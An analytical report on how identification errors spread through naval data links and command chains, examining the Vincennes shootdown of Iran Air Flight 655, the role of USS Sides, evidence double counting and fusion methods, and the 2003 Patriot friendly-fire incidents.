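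A test on the Forrestal shows how an override can go wrong. Five aircraft were to approach the ship and behave like attackers. Late in the test, five tracks were approaching, and the system had labelled four hostile and one unknown. The unknown track was an airliner, and the fifth attacker was late. An operator who knew the plan could easily have assumed the system had missed an attacker, changed the correct label to hostile, and sent the error to the whole group. The builders reported this scenario as a success, but a single scenario is little evidence of how often the system would err in real operations.

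### What the receiving operator can see

A Link 16 track can describe an aircraft in some detail. The Air Land Sea Application Center gives the example of a friendly Canadian F/A-18 fighter on combat air patrol. But the track still gives the identification without the basis for it, as Bodenmüller complained. The type and nationality might come from a flight plan, a radar signature or an operator's guess.

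Friendly aircraft themselves provide the strongest evidence of identity on the link. A unit with a Link 16 terminal regularly sends an encrypted report of its own position and identity, in a different message type from an ordinary track report. The guide lists this among the link's most important benefits and says it should reduce friendly fire. These reports protect only aircraft with a working terminal connected to the network, so they can't help an airliner.

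Units can exchange some of the raw evidence, but in separate messages. One message carries IFF data. Another carries the measured characteristics of radar signals, which electronic warfare units exchange in a dedicated part of the network. Units join only the parts they need for their work, so a missile battery could receive the label "hostile" without the radar measurements that led to it.

Translating messages between data links removes more of the context behind a label. Around 2000, some U.S. ships had Link 16 radios but still used displays built for Link 11. Their computers converted incoming Link 16 messages to the older format, losing detail and precision, and the operator could not tell which link a message had come from. Two reports that arrived by different routes could then appear to come from two sources.

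### Counting one observation twice

Double counting happens when a report returns by another route and someone treats it as new evidence. Suppose an aircraft is four times as likely to be friendly as hostile, so the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 4. A cruiser then observes behavior eight times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one, which multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1.

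The cruiser sends its assessment of the aircraft over Link 16, and another ship forwards it to Link 11. A third ship, whose radar is misaligned, fails to match the report with its own track of the aircraft. Its crew copies the assessment onto that track and reports the track under a new number. When that report reaches the cruiser, it looks like a separate assessment from another ship.

| Evidence counted by the cruiser | Odds of hostile | Probability of hostile |
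|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Its own observation | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The same observation, returned once | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The same observation, returned twice | 128 to 1 | 99% |

No one has received new evidence since the second row, so the added confidence is false, and it makes the mistake harder to correct. Suppose the crew receives evidence that is ten times as likely to come from a friendly aircraft as from a hostile one. With correct counting, the probability that the aircraft is hostile drops from 67% to 17%. After two returns, it drops only from 99% to 93%, and the crew may well still fire.

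Link 11 and Link 16 send labels rather than odds, so their computers don't perform this exact calculation. But a captain who hears "hostile" from two ships may do something like it in his head, and a fusion system that takes in other systems' finished tracks may do it explicitly.

Having only one unit report each track is a fairly good defense within a single link. The weak points are voice reports, duplicate tracks and the ships that forward data between links. The Air Land Sea Application Center therefore wanted forwarding ships to match incoming tracks with their own and report only those for which their own track quality was higher. In a later system that Lee and colleagues describe, computers choose one ship to forward each unit's data. Both measures still depend on correlating tracks correctly.

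### Recording sources and fusing cautiously

The most direct remedy is to record where data came from. Each report would list the observations behind it, such as "cruiser's radar, 10:42", and a receiver would count each observation once. If two reports share some evidence, the computer multiplies their odds and divides by the odds based on the shared evidence alone. Suppose two ships each report odds of 2 to 1 and share only the starting odds of 1 to 4. The combined odds are 2 × 2 ÷ ¼, or 16 to 1. If one ship copied everything from the other, the shared odds are also 2 to 1, so the combined odds stay at 2 to 1.

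This works only if the record of the observations behind a label survives every step. None of the standard Link 16 messages in Northrop Grumman's table is meant to list those observations. Even if one were, a ship that translated the report into an older format, or an operator who repeated it by voice, would leave them out.

Covariance intersection is a way to combine position estimates when nobody knows how much they overlap. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published it in 1997. A covariance matrix, P, describes the size and direction of an estimate's likely error, and its inverse measures how much information the estimate contains. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds the two inverses in full. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

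P⁻¹ = wP₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹

The combined position is x = P(wP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two reported positions. The computer usually chooses the weight w that minimizes the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose one radar has a typical error of one mile east to west and three miles north to south, and a second radar has the reverse. Ordinary fusion gives an error of about 0.95 miles in each direction, which is correct if the radars are independent. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 1.34 miles. If the second report is only a copy of the first, ordinary fusion would reduce the claimed errors to 0.7 and 2.1 miles, although there is no new information. Covariance intersection would leave them at one and three miles.

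The method never understates the error, however much the inputs overlap, as long as neither input understates its own error. A misaligned radar that reports an error of one mile when it is off by three breaks this condition. The method also wastes information when the sources are independent, so tracks are less precise than they could be.

Engineers can apply the same idea to identities by raising each source's odds to a fractional power before multiplying them. With equal weights, the result is the square root of the product. A returned report of 2 to 1 then leaves the odds at 2 to 1, so the false confidence shown in the table doesn't build up. But two independent reports of 2 to 1 also give 2 to 1, when the right answer in the example above was 16 to 1. A force using this rule would take longer to recognize a real attacker.

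When applied to identities, the rule is also not safe against some kinds of dependence. If two classifiers each flag 60% of hostile aircraft and 10% of friendly ones, an alarm from either multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile rather than friendly by six. Two alarms multiply the odds by 36 if the classifiers are independent, but only by six if one copies the other.

In a worse case, the two classifiers might share a fault, so that every friendly aircraft that fools one also fools the other, while they tend to catch different hostile aircraft. Both alarms would then go off for 10% of friendly aircraft, but perhaps for only 20% of hostile ones. Two alarms would only double the odds that an aircraft is hostile, which makes them weaker evidence than a single alarm considered alone. The cautious rule would still multiply the odds by six. Each classifier's own error rate doesn't show this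 problem, so engineers have to test both on the same aircraft and record how often both are wrong.

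## How did the Vincennes crew come to see a climbing airliner as a diving fighter?

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had made two errors. First, they labeled the airliner an F-14 fighter because an operator had attached another aircraft's IFF reply to its track. Then, shortly before the captain fired, they told him it was descending toward the ship, although it was still climbing. Investigators explained the first error fairly well. The cause of the second is still disputed, and one explanation involves the data link.

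### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and the comments of two senior officers. Fogarty used universal time, and later accounts differ by up to an hour on the local time. The times below are Fogarty's plus three and a half hours, the conversion Dotterway used.

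Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport its air force shared with airliners, and U.S. intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend. At 10:13 the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats. The Navy historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, notes that the cruiser had by then entered Iranian territorial waters. The gun battle took up most of Captain Will Rogers's attention until after the shootdown. One of the ship's two guns jammed at 10:20, and the ship turned hard to aim the other, which threw books and equipment off the consoles in the combat information center.

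Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late, and climbed toward Dubai along a published airway, about three miles from the centerline but well within the airway's limits. It flew almost straight toward the Vincennes, whose radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away. A radar operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable and, according to Dotterway, ruled out Flight 655 because it was scheduled to leave at 09:50.

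At 10:20 the supervisor announced a possible F-14. A minute later, the ship's senior air warfare officer told the task force commander in Bahrain, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. Around the same time, another officer noticed the track slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

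Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. The airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring the distress frequencies, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* points out that even if he had heard the warnings, he might not have realized they were meant for him. Only one warning unambiguously referred to the airliner, and another ship sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

The aircraft came within 20 miles at 10:22, but Rogers held fire because his crew had detected no radar signals from it that would support the F-14 identification. He ordered the crew to fire at about 10:24:05, 20 to 30 seconds after he first heard that it was descending. Two missiles hit the Airbus eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

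### The IFF reply from Bandar Abbas

The identification supervisor had a separate panel for questioning transponders. When he selected a track, the panel displayed replies from a small area around it, which the Navy calls a gate. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so he had to move it by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. At the speeds in the ship's data, the airliner flew six or seven miles in that time, while the gate stayed near the airport.

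The supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. A ship that far away would not normally receive a signal from ground level, but that morning a layer of air about 485 feet deep was bending radio waves along the surface of the sea.

The airliner almost certainly did not send the Mode II reply. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment, and the ship's main computer recorded only a civilian reply, Mode III code 6760, from takeoff to impact. Cox thinks an F-14 most likely sent the Mode II reply, while Fogarty also allowed for an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, called the explanation plausible but said nobody could verify the source.

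This was a wrong-track error, and the crew copied the resulting label within seconds. The supervisor announced the F-14 identification over the ship's internal voice circuit, another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain, and the air warfare officer passed the identification to Bahrain. A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, queried the transponder again and got only a Mode III reply. But Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so the crew could still read the reply as coming from an F-14.

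Several other operators later said that they had seen the Mode II reply too, but two of the men who recalled it also recalled the same wrong Mode III code, 6675. Fogarty attributed the wrong code to imperfect memory, but two people are unlikely to misremember the same four digits independently. One may have taken the code from the other, or both may have read replies from the same aircraft at Bandar Abbas, and in either case their accounts do not independently confirm each other.

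### The reported descent

The ship's computer tapes show a steady climb. The crew's later recollections agree with them fairly well until about 10:22, and then diverge.

| Local time | Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's data (feet) | Altitudes crew members recalled from that minute (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 8,000 to 9,000 |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | 9,000 to 12,000 |
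| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 to 11,000 |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Mostly 7,000 to 8,000 |

These recollections are an unreliable record of what people saw before the launch. Several crew members remembered 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that the wreckage had passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. The same figure appeared in a written report from the ship that day, before the investigators arrived. Some of the men may have misremembered a later figure as one they saw before the launch, or picked it up from one another.

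But the captain did receive reports of a descent before he fired, mainly from the tactical information coordinator. The coordinator was afraid that the gun battle was making his superiors forget the aircraft, so he used every gap on the voice circuit to update them and was shouting by the end. The air warfare officer passed these reports to Rogers without looking at the altitude on his own console. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him.

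The displays made the mistake hard to notice. The large screens could not show altitude. A console showed it as a number, and only for the track the operator had selected. It did not indicate whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the operator had to remember the previous number and compare. Rogers had selected the gunboats on his own console, and he normally relied on specialists to read the figures for him.

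Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his comments on the inquiry that three other watchstanders had supported the coordinator's belief, but added that it was "not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently". The men shared a voice circuit, so they may have agreed only because they had all heard the same report.

### Stress and misread numbers

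Fogarty could not reconcile the reports with the tapes, so he called in Navy medical specialists. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" might have played a major role. In scenario fulfillment, a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking, and attacking aircraft often dive. He also thought the officer in charge of his team was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead, and the others accepted his reports.

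This explanation fits the order of events, since the F-14 label came first. But it is hard to test, because it would fit almost any false report of an attack. Experts also disagreed about it. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes the Navy medical team, by way of Rogers's own book, as finding it "highly implausible" that five or more people would share the same misperception. Psychologists who testified to Congress that October blamed predictable failures of judgment under stress, though they relied on the official report and had not examined the crew. The medical team's objection is strong if five people misread their displays separately, but much weaker if four of them repeated one person's mistake.

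Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had confused distance with altitude, or had called out only distances, which his listeners took for altitudes. The numbers support this better than the inquiry pointed out. According to Crist, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. Someone who misread the distance in miles as an altitude in thousands of feet would see exactly that rate as the aircraft approached. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. The match could be a coincidence, but such a misreading would explain why he reported a descent while looking at the right track.

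### One track number for two aircraft

Dotterway, an Air Force captain who wrote her thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, concluded that the crew had read out data about a different aircraft. She relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who also reviewed parts of the text. Her account runs as follows:

1. The Vincennes gave the airliner track number 4474, from its own block of numbers.
2. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, a number from outside its assigned block.
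3. The Vincennes's computer correctly matched the two reports, kept 4131 and released 4474, without alerting the operators.
4. In the Gulf of Oman, the destroyer USS Spruance gave 4474 to a U.S. Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was descending and accelerating. The British destroyer HMS Manchester then joined the Vincennes's link and brought that track with it.
5. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and told him that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

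The tapes confirm part of this. At 10:22, someone at a fire control console called up track 4474 for five seconds. That track was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 360 knots. So a second aircraft had the airliner's old number, and its altitude and speed were close to those in the answer Rogers remembered.

The tapes do not show that anyone read these figures aloud. The Navy did not record the internal voice circuit, and investigators could not recover what the captain, the air warfare officer or the tactical action officer did at their consoles. The captain, Rogers, recalled his question and the answer from memory, and he had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not blame his crew's judgment. Dotterway draws only a weak connection between the five-second lookup and the answer he received.

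Fogarty found no track crossover on Link 11, by which he meant that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This does not refute her account, which is about 4474 passing from one aircraft to another. According to Rogers, Fogarty's team received a briefing on the track-number data, but Roberts found no sign that they had fully incorporated it into their report.

Dotterway's statistical argument is weaker than it seems. She collected 18 altitudes recalled by 12 crew members, then set aside those that roughly matched the ship's data and two that seemed out of place. The rest showed a much clearer descent. The correlation between time and altitude strengthened from −0.49 to −0.84, which she took as a sign of a second aircraft. But removing the recollections that fit a climb will tend to leave a descent, whether the remaining witnesses saw an A-6, misread their displays or misremembered.

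Another difficulty is that anyone who called up the A-6 would also have seen that it was 110 miles away and in a different direction. Most of the witnesses who remembered a low altitude placed the aircraft within 15 miles, so they would have had to combine the A-6's altitude with the airliner's distance.

The second difficulty is timing. The computer dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the lookup, by about 10:23:45 at the latest. Crowe wrote that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about that time. A reply about 4474 could have started the belief that the plane was descending, and two operators did recall a descent beginning at 20 miles or earlier. But such a reply can't easily explain the repeated reports of descent in the last half minute.

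Later accounts differ in how confidently they present the theory. *The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) presented the track numbers as "one possible explanation", and Roberts had earlier written that the answer might never be known with certainty. Cox presents the exchange about 4474 as fact, although the tapes do not support that much confidence.

The evidence is consistent with a mixture of causes. The A-6 best explains the high speeds that some of the crew remembered, and mistaking distance for altitude best explains the coordinator's final reports. Believing that the aircraft was an F-14 would have made both errors easier for the crew to accept.

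The type of failure therefore depends on the explanation. If the coordinator misread or distorted his own data, the error began with him alone and spread to others by voice. If stress misled several people separately, the failure was common-cause agreement. If an operator read out the A-6's figures, the failure was a wrong-track error, and the link contributed by giving the airliner a new track number while the captain still used the old one.

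The choice of explanation also affected the remedies. Fogarty recommended displaying altitude figures on the large screens, making the IFF gate follow the selected track, and researching stress. He did not recommend an alert when a track number changes.

### Approval from Bahrain

Less had almost no independent basis for judging the aircraft's identity when he gave his approval. He was aboard a command ship at a pier in Bahrain and had no usable real-time data link. Fogarty found that Less could not have verified what the Vincennes crew told him. When the air warfare officer reported an inbound F-14, Less could only accept the identification or withhold permission until he knew more.

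His staff did have one independent source, the airline schedules, which were in the operations office rather than on the plot in front of him. Someone who checked them might have asked about a late flight to Dubai, but there was little time, and the supervisor on the Vincennes had already drawn the wrong conclusion from the same kind of timetable.

Less's agreement therefore only repeated the "F-14" label he had received by voice. A data link would have let him see the aircraft's altitude and civilian IFF code for himself, but it would not have helped if his staff had looked only at the label.

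### Did the F-14 label change the outcome?

Crowe argued that without the label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would probably have had to treat it the same way. The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was flying toward the ship during a gun battle and had not answered any warnings. An attacker could also have used a civilian IFF code as a disguise.

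Some of the evidence supports him. The crew had assumed the aircraft was an enemy about three minutes before the supervisor announced an F-14. They also had reason to expect a military aircraft. U.S. ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. However, these figures cover only the aircraft that ships chose to challenge, and more than 1,700 commercial flights passed through the region's airspace in a single week. The F-14 label also did little harm to the warnings, because the crew addressed an "Iranian F-14" on the military distress frequency but still called an "unknown aircraft" on the civilian one.

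But Crowe removes the F-14 label only from the captain's final decision, and by then it had already affected other people. Less cited the F-14 identification as one of his reasons for agreeing to the engagement. The label was also on the large display when an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and nobody followed this up. If the aircraft had been labeled unknown, Less might have asked more questions and the officer might have found more support.

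The label may also have caused the second error. If Fogarty was right about scenario fulfillment, the coordinator reported a descent because he already believed the aircraft was an F-14. Even then, Crowe could argue that neither error made a difference, and he did think the descent reports were unlikely to have been decisive. Crist disagreed, writing that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If the descent reports instead came from the A-6's track or a misread number, the two errors were more independent, and Crowe's view of the label is easier to defend.

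Rogers's behavior at 20 miles doesn't settle the question. He had permission to fire on what he believed was an F-14 but waited, so the label alone was not enough to make him shoot. The captain of USS Sides had also heard the F-14 report and still judged the aircraft to be no threat. But Rogers asked for permission only after he had the label, and before he received reports that the aircraft was descending.

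Crowe may be right about the last few seconds, when Rogers had little time to reconsider, but he did not show that the previous three minutes would have gone the same way without the label. Fogarty thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the ship's computer. The computer contained neither a Mode II reply from the airliner nor a descent, so relying on it would have removed both errors.

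## Why did the correct assessment aboard USS Sides not reach the decision?

Commander David Carlson's frigate, USS Sides, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was also tracking Flight 655. Carlson judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but he told nobody outside his ship. His crew had passed on the cruiser's report of an F-14, and when he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, he assumed that Rogers had better information. Sailors on Sides had meanwhile recognized the aircraft as a civilian flight, but by Carlson's account he learned this only after the launch.

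### What the frigate's crew knew

The airliner appeared on Sides's radar at about 10:18, some 32 miles away. Carlson described what followed in interviews for a U.S. Naval Institute article. His tactical action officer told him the Vincennes had designated the contact as an F-14. Carlson glanced at a console, which showed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. His crew had detected no radar signals from it and received no answer to their radio calls. He then had them point a missile guidance radar at it, a standard warning to Iranian military aircraft. In his experience they turned for home when warned this way, but this aircraft stayed on course and kept climbing.

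Carlson told his tactical action officer that the contact was not a threat. *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends* (Stars and Stripes, 1989) quotes his reasons from the September 1989 issue of *Proceedings*, the Naval Institute's magazine: the distance at which the aircraft would pass Sides, its range and altitude, the F-14's lack of any significant known ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals, and precedent. Fogarty's inquiry for the US Department of Defense had recorded nearly the same list in July 1988, so Carlson did not invent the assessment after reading the Navy's findings.

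Carlson correctly judged that the contact was not a threat, even though he had accepted its misidentification as an F-14. His assessment took into account an F-14's weapons, which would be relevant only if the aircraft might be an F-14. Cox writes that Carlson assessed the contact as a civilian airliner, but neither Fogarty's record nor Carlson's own account supports that.

Some of his reasoning would not have reassured Rogers. The aircraft was going to pass Sides at a distance, but it was flying almost straight at Vincennes. The two captains could also disagree about the F-14's weapons. Fogarty judged that Iranian F-14s could use Maverick missiles, bombs and rockets, though he found no record of one making a bombing attack. The aircraft's lack of reaction to the missile radar was also ambiguous, because airliners normally cannot detect such a beam, but a pilot determined to attack might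 detect it and continue.

Others on Sides identified the aircraft correctly. One sailor recalled reading a civilian IFF code, 6707, and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and concluding it was a "haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular Iran Air service. A second recalled that they both reported this to the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. So the correct identification seems to have stopped within Sides, before Carlson had to decide whether to send anything.

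| Local time, as Fogarty placed events | Aboard Sides | What Sides transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | Crew detects the aircraft and locks a missile radar on it | A Link 11 message that it had weapons on the target |
| 10:21 | Sailor concludes that it is a "haj" flight | No report of this to the Vincennes |
| 10:23 | Carlson judges it a non-threat; others shout about a commercial aircraft | A radio warning to the aircraft sending code 6760 |
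| 10:24 | Carlson is still thinking when the Vincennes fires | Nothing further about the aircraft's identity |

The two messages Sides sent were of little help. Anyone on the Vincennes who noticed the first would have taken it as a sign that Sides was ready to shoot too. The second contained the airliner's true civilian code, and a radio operator on the Vincennes remembered another ship issuing a challenge just as he was about to give the final warning. But Sides addressed that message to the pilot and did not use it to tell Rogers that he had the wrong aircraft.

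### Three minutes or one

Accounts differ by about two minutes on when Carlson made his assessment, and therefore on how long he had to object. Fogarty lists it at 10:23, with the aircraft at 11,000 feet, less than a minute before Rogers gave the order to fire. In the later interviews, Carlson said he had already made up his mind and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane when he overheard Rogers's plan to shoot at 20 miles. That announcement came at 10:21, about three minutes before the order.

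Carlson remembered the aircraft being at about 7,000 feet when he heard Rogers, which matches the cruiser's data for 10:21. The published inquiry contained that figure, so he could have picked it up there, which weakens the match as evidence. Fogarty had no data tapes from Sides and had to estimate some of the times. Carlson's memory and Fogarty's record may both be partly right. Carlson said he went through his reasoning again after the announcement, and the 11,000 feet in Fogarty's record could come from then.

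The time of the crew's identification is also uncertain. Fogarty's timeline puts the "haj" conclusion at 10:21, while the Naval Institute's article puts the specialists' identification of the code almost at the moment of launch. If the later time is right, nobody on Sides could have corrected the F-14 label in time, however well they communicated.

### Why Carlson stayed silent

In 1989 Carlson described his silence as an oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes him saying he "wondered aloud in disbelief" but "did not think to push for a reevaluation of IFF". In interviews he also explained that Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team aboard, so he thought, "He must know something I don't know." Carlson was still trying to work out why he was wrong when Vincennes launched its missiles. Cox likewise writes that Carlson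 assumed the cruiser's radar gave it the better picture.

The Vincennes had the better radar, and its data supported Carlson's assessment. The altitudes the cruiser sent over the data link showed the aircraft climbing from 10,500 feet at 10:23 to 12,500 feet at 10:24. Carlson deferred to what he supposed the cruiser's crew had learned from their equipment, and he couldn't see that they had misread it. Deferring to the ship with the better radar is usually sensible, and the Navy had built that preference into its track quality scores. The intelligence team was a better reason for Carlson to doubt his own assessment, because he had no way to check what it knew.

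His deference is more surprising given his opinion of the ship. He wrote that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit", and that officers had joked about the "Robo Cruiser" before the shootdown. Perhaps he distrusted Rogers's judgment but not the cruiser's information. His opinion may also have grown harsher after the shootdown.

The chain of command gave Carlson further reason to hesitate. The Vincennes was responsible for the whole force's air defense, and its air warfare officer relayed to Bahrain what Sides and the other frigate could see. An objection sent through the normal route would have gone first to that officer, who had reported the F-14. At about 10:20, the destroyer squadron commander ordered Rogers to take tactical control of Sides, so by objecting Carlson would have contradicted the officer who was just taking charge of his ship.

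Yet Carlson knew that an objection could succeed. On June 2, the Vincennes had taken control of Sides and ordered it to fall in about 1,500 yards behind an Iranian frigate that was searching a merchant ship. Carlson was in the combat information center when Captain Robert Hattan, whom he was about to replace, protested by radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed, released Sides from the cruiser's control and told the Vincennes to back off. But Hattan held the same rank as Rogers and was objecting to an order given to his own ship, in a confrontation that developed more slowly. Carlson was one rank lower and would have been disputing Rogers's decision to defend the Vincennes.

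### How independent was Sides?

Sides had its own radar, IFF equipment and crew. This independence mattered most for the F-14 label, which came from a misplaced IFF gate that Sides did not share. The Sides crew members whose readings Fogarty reported remembered only civilian codes beginning with 67, and none reported the military reply.

Other evidence that seemed independent had a common cause. Both ships called the pilot on frequencies he was probably not monitoring, so the second ship's unanswered calls added almost no new evidence. None of the three U.S. warships nearby detected the Airbus's weather radar. Carlson counted the lack of signals in the aircraft's favor. Rogers delayed firing because of it, but he also knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off.

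The F-14 identification used aboard Sides was a copied label that came from the Vincennes. Sides's tactical action officer recalled that he first became aware of the aircraft when the Vincennes reported an F-14. Carlson therefore asked whether this F-14 was dangerous instead of asking what the aircraft was. He accepted the identification, but he did not share the judgment that the aircraft was attacking.

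Sides was therefore a partial check. Until the sailors' identification reached him, Carlson could have told Rogers that the contact was climbing and that its behavior did not look like an attack, but not that it was an airliner.

### Rogers's defense and the problem of hindsight

In October 1988, before Carlson's article appeared, Rogers told reporters that the Iranians bore most of the blame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home*. In his 1992 book, *Storm Center*, he wrote that just before he authorized the launch, he again asked his crew to verify that the IFF code was Iranian and military, and they reaffirmed it. If Rogers's memory is accurate, he asked for the recheck that Carlson wished he had demanded, and the crew gave the same wrong answer.

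Admiral Crowe defended Rogers based on what Rogers knew at the time. He wrote that Rogers was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gun battle until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". This is a fair standard for judging whether Rogers was culpable, but it does not address Carlson's statement to the investigators that the force as a whole had enough information to prevent the shootdown if people had processed it properly.

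Carlson complained that Fogarty never addressed this point, and the published report supports his complaint. It lists Carlson's assessment in the timeline, but none of its recommendations deals with how one ship should challenge another's identification. Carlson thought the investigators avoided the subject because blaming him would have led to Rogers and then to Rear Admiral Less. A simpler explanation is that Fogarty concentrated on the information available to Rogers, which did not include an assessment that never left Sides.

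Hindsight affects some parts of Carlson's account more than others. His judgment that the aircraft was not a threat is well supported, because he gave it to investigators within weeks of the shootdown. His memory of how strongly he disbelieved Rogers is less secure, because he published it 14 months after the shootdown, when everyone knew that the aircraft was an airliner. He disliked Rogers and had a motive to criticize him, but he also volunteered that he bore "some responsibility for this mess", which is hard to explain as self-protection.

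### Would a message have changed the outcome?

If Carlson had spoken at 10:21, there was time, since a sentence takes ten seconds to say and about three minutes remained. If he formed his view at 10:23, it is unlikely that a message could have passed through the cruiser's air warfare officer and reached a captain fighting gunboats in less than a minute.

It is harder to say whether Rogers would have believed it. He had held fire at 20 miles, so he was open to doubt, and another captain's opinion might have strengthened that doubt. But he later fired even though one of his own officers had suggested the aircraft might be commercial and the cruiser's computer held the correct data.

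The content of the message would have mattered as much as its timing. "F-14, but not a threat" would have disputed the threat but seemed to confirm the identification, and Less, listening in Bahrain, might have taken it as a second report of an F-14. "Commercial aircraft, code 6760, climbing" would have been much better because it contradicted the F-14 label, and the air warfare officer could have checked the altitude on his own console in seconds.

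Even a report that the aircraft was climbing would have added little at 10:21, when the altitudes reaching Rogers were still correct. Such a report would have helped only in the last half minute, once Rogers's crew began reporting a descent. Carlson could not hear those reports, so he didn't know that they conflicted with his own radar.

Less may have been the better person to persuade, because his only source for the F-14 identification was Vincennes, and a conflicting report from Sides would have given him a reason to hesitate. But Rogers's first duty under the rules of engagement was to defend his ship, and he might have fired without approval if he believed an attack was seconds away. A clear report at 10:21 that the aircraft was an airliner would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the shootdown, but the message Carlson was actually in a position to send would have had a smaller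 chance.

An independent observer prevents a mistake only if the disagreement reaches the person who fires and that person heeds it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second ship's operators correctly identify 90% of the aircraft that the first ship gets wrong. Half of these identifications reach the second ship's captain in time, he transmits half of those to the first ship, and its captain heeds half of what he receives. The second ship then prevents about 11% of the mistakes. Perfect sensors would raise this only to 12.5%, while a second captain who always transmitted would double it to 22.5%.

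A ship is more likely to share its assessment if the firing ship asks for it. Fogarty's timeline lists no request from Rogers or Less for Sides's view of the aircraft. If either had asked, Carlson would not have had to decide whether to contradict a senior officer with a better radar, and he might have asked his own operators what code they were reading.

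## Did a network spread the error in the 2003 Patriot incidents?

Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado bomber, killing both crew members. A day later, a U.S. F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. On April 2, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The crew that hit the Tornado was largely cut off from the network, so the network did not spread that error. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and their headquarters all reported a missile, and each matching report made them more certain. It is less clear whether any of them first got the false label from the network.

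### The Tornado and a battery on its own

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time, when it had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet.

The battery had no orders to defend against aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's task in the war was to stop ballistic missiles, and batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, as the rules of engagement allowed.

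U.S. and British investigators emphasized different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarized, listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British list explains more, because a failed transponder accounts for the missing identification signal but not for why the Patriot's computer classified a jet descending toward its own base as a missile. The computer did so because the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad.

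*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis (McCarthy, 2013), gives an approximate timeline in which the battery detected the Tornado when the jet re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, and the computer classified it as a missile only when it began to descend. If that order is right, the computer had already tracked the jet flying like an aircraft, but the start of the descent outweighed the earlier tracking data.

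The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may count from different moments. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited for part of a minute, but hardly with only ten seconds to decide while expecting a missile to hit its radar. Either way, the Army had trained crews to engage early, and their training had not covered how to recognize false alarms.

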